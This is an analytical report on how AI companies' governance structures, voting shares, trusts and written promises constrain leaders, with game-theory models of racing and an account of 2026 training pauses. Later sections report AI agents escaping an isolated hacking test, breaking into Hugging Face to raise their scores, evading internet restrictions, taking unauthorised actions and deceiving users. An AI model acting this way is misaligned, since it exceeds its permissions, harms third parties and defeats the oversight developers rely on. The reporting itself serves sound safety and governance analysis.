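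## Whether a company's structure can hold its leaders to their aims

A company that moves computing power from customers to safety research loses sales. Its leaders may accept that loss in an essay but find it much harder to accept when a rival is gaining. One remedy is precommitment, which means limiting now what they can choose later under pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried this by letting a separate body choose most or all of the directors who oversee the chief executive.

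### Protection from investors and protection from leaders

A company's structure can protect its leaders from investors, so that shareholders cannot dismiss them for turning down profit. It can also give someone the power to stop the leaders if they abandon the company's mission. People often call both "mission protection", but a company can have either one without the other.

Zuckerberg's voting control of Meta lets him ignore investors who think he spends too much on AI, and it would also let him ignore anyone who thought he was neglecting safety. By contrast, OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive at will in 2023, but it could not withstand pressure from the investors and employees who wanted him back.

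Whether an arrangement binds a leader depends on who can undo it, and one that the leader can undo alone is only a statement of intent.

### How Anthropic divides control

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh profit, the company's public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This requirement gives them more freedom than it takes away. A shareholder who sues over how the board traded safety against profit will probably lose, whichever the board favored, as long as it weighed both. Only shareholders can bring such a suit, so a member of the public who fears Anthropic's models cannot enforce this requirement.

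The company added the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the design as outside lawyers, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust is a purpose trust, so the trustees must serve an aim instead of named beneficiaries. The aim includes making sure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors.

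The founders' special share is newer. The Information reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that Anthropic wanted to help insulate its founders from outside shareholder pressure. The listing closed on 20 November 2026, and the new charter is in force. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the final prospectus gives the trust four of the seven board seats and leaves three to the general shareholder vote.

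| Class of share | Who holds it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Who fills four of the seven board seats |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, and so the other three seats |
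| E | Employees who are not founders | A few special matters |

According to Financial Express, each founder who remains in the founders' company has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Four of the seven can therefore control the general vote. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders. Public investors therefore gain real influence only when the founders are deadlocked.

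The Class F share carries no claim on profits, and issuing more stock does not dilute it. The founders also own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares between them, roughly 13% of the company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. If they all do, they will own less than 3% of Anthropic and still hold most of the votes. The pledges weaken their financial reason to put profit first, though each founder would still keep about $4 billion at the offering price.

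Anthropic allots Class E shares to employees almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, and the shares carry no claim on profits. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The 2023 terms already let a large enough supermajority of shareholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent, a provision that Morley and his co-authors called a "failsafe" for stockholders.

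The public cannot outvote the founders or the trust. The founders hold a majority in the general vote that the trust cannot change, but they cannot remove the trust's directors by themselves. The trust can win a boardroom dispute only if the founders do not win over enough employees.

Founder control ends if fewer than three founders remain in their company for 90 consecutive days. A transition of 450 days follows, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing, according to IBTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The two periods total about a year and a half, although the Los Angeles Times put it at about three years. The trust's share has no expiry date. Five of the seven founders would have to leave before the 90 days began, and Amodei expects the most dangerous period to come within a few years, so the founders will probably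 still have control then.

### How strong the trust has been so far

The trust has been slow to use its power. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, noted that one director, Jay Kreps, stepped down the next month, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The seat was still empty on 7 October, when the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, described the charter then in force, under which the chief executive broke ties. For more than four months, then, the trustees had not used their right to choose a majority, and Amodei would have had the deciding vote in an even split.

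The trustees also have little expertise in alignment. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. The fifth seat was empty at the listing. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Kingston made a similar complaint before Stubbs joined, though he mentioned that Bernanke had endorsed a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Trustees can judge whether managers are being reckless without training models themselves, but they need someone they trust to explain the evidence, and most of the people who understand it best work for Anthropic.

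Some details also tie the trust more closely to the company it is supposed to check. Trustees serve one-year terms, so the other trustees can soon drop one they find difficult. They must also notify the board's nominating and governance committee of new appointments. This is the only committee for which Anthropic has claimed an exemption from Nasdaq's independence rules. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption as a "controlled company" because the trust has the power to elect most of the board. None of this proves that anyone pressures the trustees. As of October, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, which would show more of the rules for choosing and overruling them.

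### What OpenAI learned from dismissing Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it created a commercial arm in 2019, the nonprofit's board kept control and owed its duty to the mission rather than to investors. On paper this was a stricter precommitment than Anthropic's, because the directors could dismiss the chief executive directly and most of them held no equity.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many also stood to lose money, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him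 left the board. In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) uses the episode to ask who would be able to say no at Anthropic.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board. OpenAI reported in March 2024 that the firm had found that trust had broken down, that the old board had acted within its authority, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The episode shows that a board may have every legal right to remove a leader and still fail if the employees can leave and take the company's value with them. It does not show staff choosing money over safety, because the firm did not find that concerns about product safety had caused the dismissal.

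The old board also made mistakes, giving staff almost no explanation and failing to prepare its largest investor. A board with published evidence of danger might have kept some employees on its side.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. It decided in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states and could have challenged the plan in court. In the restructuring of 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about 26% of the new company and can appoint and remove the company's directors.

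Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, listed the conditions in a statement of no objection:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards and halt the release of a model, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and may observe the company's board meetings.
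- Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including that chair, must have no seat on the company's board.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, reached a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on similar safety terms, and OpenAI agreed to stay in the state.

These terms are stricter about releases than anything known about Anthropic's structure. OpenAI's directors must not consider profit when deciding on safety, while Anthropic's directors balance it against the company's purpose. Public officials also monitor OpenAI because it started as a charity. Anthropic did not, so no attorney general has the same power over it.

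The weak point is that the Foundation's board mostly supervises itself. At the restructuring, Altman and every other Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, also sat on the company's board. Having two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board, instead of one, still leaves most of its members on both. The mission-only rule also depends on what the directors decide to call a safety issue.

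### Google, SpaceX, Meta and Microsoft

Hassabis wanted an outside check and did not get one. DeepMind asked for an ethics board as a condition of its sale to Google in 2014. Its founders later spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, modelled partly on nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had refused to grant that structure.

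A decision about a risky Google model now passes from Kavukcuoglu to Pichai and, if necessary, to Alphabet's board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, could still replace the board's directors because their special shares carry just over half the votes. They told investors in 2004 that this share structure would let managers think long term and would make a takeover harder. One of them, Page, alarmed Musk with his attitude to AI safety.

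In January 2024, Musk wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes, "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned". That is a sensible standard, but SpaceX, which now owns xAI, does not meet it, because its listing concentrated power in his hands. xAI dropped its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

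Zuckerberg holds about 61% of Meta's votes and defends his control by citing his own experience. He told employees in 2019, in a recording that The Verge obtained, that without it "there were several points where I would've been fired". He was thinking partly of 2006, when he turned down an offer from Yahoo that others wanted him to accept. He was right about Yahoo, but the same control would have made him just as hard to dismiss if he had been wrong.

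Microsoft has none of these devices. Ordinary shareholders elect the board that oversees Nadella, so of these leaders he is the most exposed to investors who want faster returns and the easiest to remove.

| Company | Who can remove the person in charge | Who outside management can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board, on which the trust fills four of seven seats | The board, by majority vote |
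| OpenAI | The company's board, which the Foundation appoints | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, or the board |
| Google DeepMind | Pichai, or Alphabet's board above him | Alphabet's board, subject to Page and Brin |
| xAI | In practice, nobody but Musk | In practice, nobody |
| Meta | In practice, nobody but Zuckerberg | In practice, nobody |
| Microsoft | The board, which shareholders elect | The board |

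### When the trustees want to stop a release

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model. A rival has just launched a better model than any Anthropic sells, and customers are starting to leave. Late tests suggest that Anthropic's new model may hide what it is doing. The founders think the safeguards are good enough and want to ship on Monday, but the trustees want to wait.

The trustees cannot order a delay, because Anthropic's filing gives them no authority over daily management and strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. They cannot dismiss Amodei either, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* They may not know about the problem in time. The charter in force before the listing gave them advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but an ordinary product launch is not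 obviously one of those.

If the trustees do know, they can call the four directors they elected, but those directors owe their duty to the company and must make up their own minds. If any of the four sides with the founders, the launch goes ahead. If all four agree with the trustees, the board can vote four to three to postpone it, and could replace the chief executive if he refused.

A majority of one is fragile. Imagine that each of the four has an 80% chance of voting to delay, independently of the others, and that the other three directors all want to ship. The chance that the delay passes is

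0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%.

If one of the trust's seats were empty, as one was for much of 2026, and the chief executive still broke ties, the chance would be zero.

The trustees could then remove a director who disagreed with them and elect another. But they would have to find someone willing to join a public fight at short notice, and one of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement, so they probably couldn't do this before the model's release on Monday. Anthropic could still withdraw the model afterwards, since customers use it on machines that Anthropic controls, but that would not undo any harm already done.

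If the trustees did win the vote, the founders could appeal to the employees, since together they can overrule the trust. Anthropic's rules formally allow something close to what happened informally at OpenAI in 2023. Staff might well support the trustees, since many joined because of safety and some have left over it. But they also own stock, admire the founders and would be watching a rival take their customers.

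OpenAI's committee could settle the same dispute quickly. It would not have to replace anyone, and its directors would not be allowed to weigh lost revenue against the danger. Altman could appeal to the Foundation's board, which appoints the committee, and it would help him that the board's members know what happened to the directors who defied him in 2023.

At Google, an argument over whether to ship would end with Pichai unless a director or one of the two founders took it up. Researchers could object, resign or talk to the press. Researchers at xAI and Meta could do the same, but the only person they would need to persuade is the one who wants to ship. Microsoft's board could stop Nadella, but shareholders angry about the lost sales could later vote against its members.

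### Whether founders should hold the votes

Founders who control the votes can act quickly and give up money without asking permission. If Amodei decided to hold back a model for six months, investors who lost billions could sell their shares but could not vote him out. He promised on the day of the listing not to bend to business pressure, and the Class F share makes that promise easier to keep. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic also told investors its structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover offer harder.

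Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that seem to support founder control. Since 1980, technology companies that went public with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies can demand more votes, which might explain much of the gap. Share prices also don't measure how faithfully a company keeps to a mission that may cost investors money.

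The trust already elects most of the board, so investors could not have taken control of the board without the trust's four seats. The founders' added protection is best explained as a safeguard for the trust itself. If shareholders can amend the trust by supermajority, investors might one day have gathered enough votes to do so. Now that the founders hold 50.1%, investors cannot amend it alone, provided that the Class F share counts in that vote. This would protect the trust from investors, but it would also mean that anyone who wanted to weaken the trust needed the founders' consent.

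Voting rules protect a company from commercial pressure less than they seem to, because much of that pressure comes through contracts, which can give suppliers influence without a vote. Zinner reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic's computing equipment, offers to finance some of the rent and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock. Google's holding carries no ordinary vote, but Google can provide another $10 billion of financing on certain conditions. There is no sign that a supplier has used such rights to influence a safety decision.

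The case against founder control is that nobody outside the company can reliably correct the founders when they are wrong. Freedom from outside pressure lets Amodei slow down, but it also lets Zuckerberg spend heavily on going faster. Because founder control helps leaders do what they already want, its effect on safety depends on their judgement.

Four of Anthropic's seven founders must agree, which is a real improvement on Meta, where control rests with one founder. But the seven include a brother and sister, worked together before they founded the company, and have defended the same strategy for almost six years. They are most likely to agree on the assumptions that an outsider would want to question, such as that staying at the frontier is worth the risk.

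The trust is a better reply, and some modest changes would make it stronger. Anthropic could publish the full trust agreement, as loops has asked, and set a deadline for filling empty seats. The trustees could appoint someone who has worked on alignment. Above all, the company could let the trustees postpone a release on their own authority for a fixed period of, say, 30 days. That would give them time to examine the evidence and replace a director before the model went on sale, without putting them in charge of the business.

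## Promises to stop, and the case for slowing together

Whoever has the power to delay a model still needs a rule for when to use it, and rivals make that rule hard to write. A company that stops alone may hand the lead to someone less careful, while a company that waits for everyone else may never stop. Leaders have made three kinds of promise about this:

- An unconditional promise is to stop when the danger reaches some level, whatever other companies do.
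- A matching promise is to stop if the others stop.
- A verified promise is to stop if good evidence shows that the others have stopped.

Matching and verified promises are both conditional commitments, which require restraint only if something else is true. The difference between them matters because companies train their models in secret. A company that has made a matching promise has to guess what its rivals are doing, and if it wants to carry on, it can guess that they are cheating. A verified promise has no effect until someone supplies the evidence, but after that outsiders can tell whether the company has kept it.

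### What the companies have put in writing

| Text | The promise | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | To stop competing with a careful project that is about to build AGI first, and help it | Close to unconditional | On OpenAI's website in June 2026, but missing from its April 2026 principles |
| Anthropic's scaling policy (2023) | To stop training if safeguards are not ready | Unconditional in its wording | Replaced on 24 February 2026 |
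| Anthropic's scaling policy, version 3.4 (2026) | To delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all its close competitors are demonstrably careful | Verified | In force since 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | To keep safeguards, with an option to adjust them if a rival releases a risky model without any | Matching, in reverse | In force in September 2026, with a new version in preparation |

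In its Charter, OpenAI said it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised to assist a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, typically one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The rival would need only good values and a concern for safety, but OpenAI would judge whether it had them, and the clause applies only when the rival is ahead. If two companies were level, each could think itself more likely to win, and both could race to the end without breaking such a promise.

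Altman (2026) left the clause out of *Our principles*, a change Desmarais (2026) noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Altman wrote instead that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. He also promised to be open about when and why the company's principles change, but did not mention the old clause. OpenAI has not formally withdrawn it, but it can't be relied on.

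Anthropic's 2023 policy went further than the Charter because it concerned the company's own models. Under it, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a dangerous threshold unless it could be certain of safety, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Explaining the 2026 rewrite, co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

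The argument is sound if a pause lasts long enough for a company to lose its place at the frontier. But Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before keeping it required such a pause. Anthropic also already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal defence, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It concedes that readers could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself irrevocably. When the same post appeared on the forum LessWrong, commenters argued over an early description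 of such policies, which promised to delay "if needed" until protections were in place. One granted that the description did not mention pausing alone, but found it odd to assume an unstated exception for cases where rivals kept going. The warning probably clears Anthropic of breaking its own rules. But it also means that the company's promise depended on other developers making similar ones, and that the company let people think it was unconditional.

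The new policy keeps some unconditional commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives the example of protections against chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic will maintain whatever its competitors do. The policy's promises to delay are in an appendix and apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

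These conditions would rarely hold. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which puts the company near the threshold, though METR measured well-specified tasks and the policy counts capabilities as a whole. Even past the threshold, Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that OpenAI was far behind, and strong evidence about every competitor would have to cover xAI. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. In April, it clarified that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances. It did not commit to doing so, though it has since used that freedom.

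OpenAI's 2025 clause, by contrast, concerns when to relax safeguards. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. This condition is weaker than it looks, because once criminals can use a rival's unprotected model, a second one adds little risk. So OpenAI could often argue that dropping a safeguard would not increase overall risk.

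The same framework has a firmer rule for any model that reaches its "Critical" level of capability, requiring safeguards during development as well as before release (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it handles the most serious risks. In September, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, cited it in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* as requiring OpenAI to slow or stop when it cannot sufficiently safeguard a system. By then OpenAI was already preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

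The newest promises sound unconditional again. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control, and they asked other developers to commit to the same, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. On the same day, Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe in safe AI. Neither company said what evidence would persuade it, so outsiders could not tell whether either had broken its promise, though Anthropic's narrower appendix does give them something to check.

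### A game between two companies

A simple game shows when a promise to slow down can work. Suppose that two companies each choose whether to slow or to race, with these invented payoffs for the company making the choice:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 or 2 | 1 |

Two rival companies do well if both slow down and badly if both race. A company that slows alone does worst, because it loses its lead and still has to live with whatever its rival builds. The outcome depends on how much a company gains by racing while its rival holds back.

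If racing while the rival slows is worth 4, each company does better by racing whatever the rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing together. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promises to slow fail without enforcement because each company gains by breaking its promise and its rival knows that.

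If racing against a slow rival pays only 2, a company that trusts its rival should slow as well. Let p be the chance that the rival slows. Slowing is worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Slowing is better when

3p > 1 + p, or p > ½.

A company should therefore slow down if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will. Even here, a rival's announcement that it is slowing is weak evidence, because a rival that plans to race has a reason to announce the same thing. If the announcement persuades the company to slow, the rival gets 2 instead of 1.

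Which game the companies are playing depends partly on how likely their leaders think they are to lose control of a model. Suppose a company that races alone gets 4 if all goes well and 0 if it loses control. A leader who puts the chance of losing control at one in two expects an average payoff of 2 from racing alone, while a leader who thinks the danger negligible still expects 4. Two companies in the same race can therefore be playing different games, and an alarming incident can change the game by changing how leaders judge the danger.

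Adding companies makes trust harder. If slowing benefits a company only when all four of its rivals slow too, then expecting even one of them to race removes the reason to slow. If the rivals decide independently, each has to be about 84% likely to slow for the chance that all four do to reach 50%.

Enforcement does not have to come from a court. Say that two companies make this choice every month for a year, that racing alone pays 4, and that each has promised to slow for as long as it sees the other doing so. Keeping the promise earns each of them 12 × 3 = 36. A company that cheats for k months before its rival notices earns

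4k + (12 − k) = 12 + 3k,

which is less than 36 as long as the rival notices within eight months. So verified promises can work even in the prisoner's dilemma, because the rival's response punishes the cheat. The calculation fails if a secret lead of a few months is enough to settle the race, since the punishment would then come too late.

### Proposals that raise trust and proposals that change payoffs

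Embedded evaluators raise trust. The incident reports that Lehane wants would too, as would the safety standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form by early 2027, which Mowshowitz describes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. All of these help a company find out whether its rivals have slowed, but a company that raced anyway would suffer only damage to its reputation.

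If a company is fined more than 1 for racing, whatever its rival does, slowing becomes the better choice even in the prisoner's dilemma. In the milder game, a fine of 0.5 means a company needs to be only 25% sure that its rival will slow, down from 50%. Even without a fine, it needs to be only a third sure if it can keep its data centres busy serving customers while it waits, so that the payoff from slowing alone is 0.5 instead of 0.

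Amodei and Altman disagree about how much companies can do before governments act. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, in The Free Press Journal, quotes Altman's answer that OpenAI did not need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation". Both can be right. A company can raise trust by admitting evaluators on its own, but it may need legal protection to join an agreement that limits every company's pace.

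By November OpenAI was describing the problem in much the same terms as the game. It said it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies keep comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. It proposed a series of capability thresholds, which a company could pass only by showing that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and would publish its own figures even though they are commercially sensitive.

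An older model of AI races gives some reason to worry about that kind of openness. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) describes teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the chance that its AI is safe, and if it isn't safe, everybody gets nothing. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them.

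Suppose that there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. If the leader takes too much care, the other team will find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. The most care that the leader can take without provoking this is

lead ÷ e,

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader takes 0.3 of full care, and disaster follows 70% of the time. If enmity falls by half, care rises to 0.6. More teams and more enmity can both increase the danger. So does information, which surprised the three researchers, because teams that know how close the race is take more risks.

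Companies would learn from perplexity figures how close the race is, whereas they learn from evaluators how careful their rivals are. The model's warning applies only to the perplexity figures. OpenAI's whole purpose in publishing those figures is to let companies agree on thresholds, which the teams in the model cannot do, so the warning is a reason for caution but doesn't refute the case for publishing. The model also makes OpenAI's old promise to help a rival look more useful than its wording suggests, because a company that expects to share in another's success has less reason to cut corners. Anthropic's promise to delay only while it has a significant lead is close to what the leading team does in the model anyway.

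### How minds changed in 2026

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) raised the possibility that the whole field might eventually need to slow down as AI came closer to improving itself. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would help build the systems needed for a credible slowdown or pause. That week, OpenAI's position was that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single lab or company should decide the pace (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

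In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models' agents reached the open internet, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took information that helped them score higher, according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei calls the economic damage minimal. The incident mattered because nobody had told the agents to attack a real company, and because the isolation that developers rely on had failed. The agents' behaviour is weaker evidence of what models do in ordinary work, since OpenAI had set them a hacking test, but Amodei's argument does not depend on how models behave in ordinary work. He fears that equally misaligned but more capable agents could have done catastrophic damage, and he wants every frontier company to act as if the incident had been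 its own.

Staff at AI companies also petitioned for a slower pace, and Amodei's essay links the phrase "pacing the frontier" to a site of that name. In terms of the game, a petition raises trust a little, because a company whose own researchers want to slow down is more likely to do so and would find it harder to hide cheating.

Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind in September. One was the incident, and the other was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He still thought a pause in 2023 would have been wasted on models too weak to be worth studying, whereas he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This explains why extra time is worth more now than in 2023, but not why a company should slow now rather than next year, when researchers will learn even more from the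 models. The case for slowing now depends on his other claim, that the danger is growing faster than the knowledge.

He asked for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Companies would take the time they need to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

The other leaders' answers differed in how much they committed to:

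- Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. He said OpenAI had discussed little else as much in recent weeks, and on embedded evaluators he added, "we will do the same".
- Musk wrote, "Dario is right."
- Hassabis endorsed the essay and pointed to Google's plan for an industry standards body.

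Musk's answer does not commit xAI to a delay, a limit or an evaluator. Hassabis's answer is consistent with a view Semafor attributed to him and Amodei in February, that no company could slow down alone without regulators. Altman went furthest. Two days later he accepted that OpenAI would move more slowly than it could and that this would have real downsides, though he explained that "when we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'". He also wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", which is close to an unconditional promise, although OpenAI decides what counts as reckless. Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" in his own post.

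### What the companies held back

Between July and November, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed or stopped work five times.

| When in 2026 | Company | What it held back | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions |
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), for two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that the coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level in hacking |
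| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | An agent got past internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot |
| Late September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception than its predecessor, and acting without permission |
| November to January | Anthropic | Initial training of its next frontier model, for at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

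Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic paused some training in the summer. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reported that OpenAI did the same in August. OpenAI was following its own written framework, which requires safeguards during the development of a "Critical" model. The company slowed when its early results suggested that it might soon have one.

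In the first four cases, the company was responding at least partly to trouble with its own models. A developer has selfish reasons to respond, since another break-in could bring lawsuits or worse. GPT-6.1 Astra would also have been a poor product, because it was not always honest about what it had done for users and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. According to Mowshowitz, Altman told CNBC that shelving it was part of the normal course of business. OpenAI also hoped to train the same base model further, so it lost a release but not the whole investment. These decisions still deserve some credit, because a more reckless company could have shipped the model and apologised later.

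Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to reciprocate. Anthropic had the strongest models at the time, so he proposed that it release no new top models until about the end of the year unless OpenAI upgraded its own or someone else caught up. The promise would have had clear conditions, and rivals and customers could have seen at once whether Anthropic kept it.

Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence of willingness to slow, because no incident forced it. In its prospectus a month earlier, the company had reportedly treated pacing as a matter for the whole industry, which would have excused it from acting alone. But on 30 November Amodei announced that the next model's initial training would start in January instead of November. Anthropic also held back new frontier releases and barred new models from research on their successors for 14 days. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model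 to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety projects, and that it had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry whose leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He has a point, since six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. But part of the work, such as making its models harder to steal, also served Anthropic's own interests. And a company that postpones the initial training of one model can still improve the models it already has.

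The delay fits oddly with Anthropic's warning, in the reasoning behind its scaling policy, that a developer pausing alone could make the world less safe. Anthropic probably delayed anyway because a company can pause briefly without losing its place at the frontier. In the game, a company that slows alone gets 0, but one that slows for six weeks loses much less than one that slows for a year. Anthropic has shown that it will accept the smaller loss, and its policy suggests that it would not promise in advance to accept the larger one.

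OpenAI made changes that apply to every model. It said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that teams of its strongest models constantly try to escape so that staff can find weaknesses. It monitors models in every internal use that involves tools. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI also prepares safety cases, structured arguments from evidence that a training run or release is safe enough. Brockman said the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during one stretch of security work, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

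OpenAI says that these requirements slow its releases. If so, they may slow it more in the long run than a single six-week delay, because the delay recurs with each model. Outsiders cannot easily check this, since OpenAI decides how strong a safety case has to be and does not publish how long each review takes.

Google's position is less clear. Hassabis answered Amodei with a plan for a standards body rather than a pause, and by December Google's Gemini 4 was among the strongest models on the market. Meta sped up in August, according to the PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after their leaders had called for a slower pace, according to a Washington Post report cited by the Tribune. Releases are an imperfect test of whether a company is slowing down, because it can sell a model that it finished months earlier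 while it slows the training of the next. But they are the part of the process that rivals can see, and each one gives rivals a reason to hurry.

### Making a new model wait before it builds the next

The 14-day rule is the most specific limit Anthropic has placed on recursive self-improvement. Its period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

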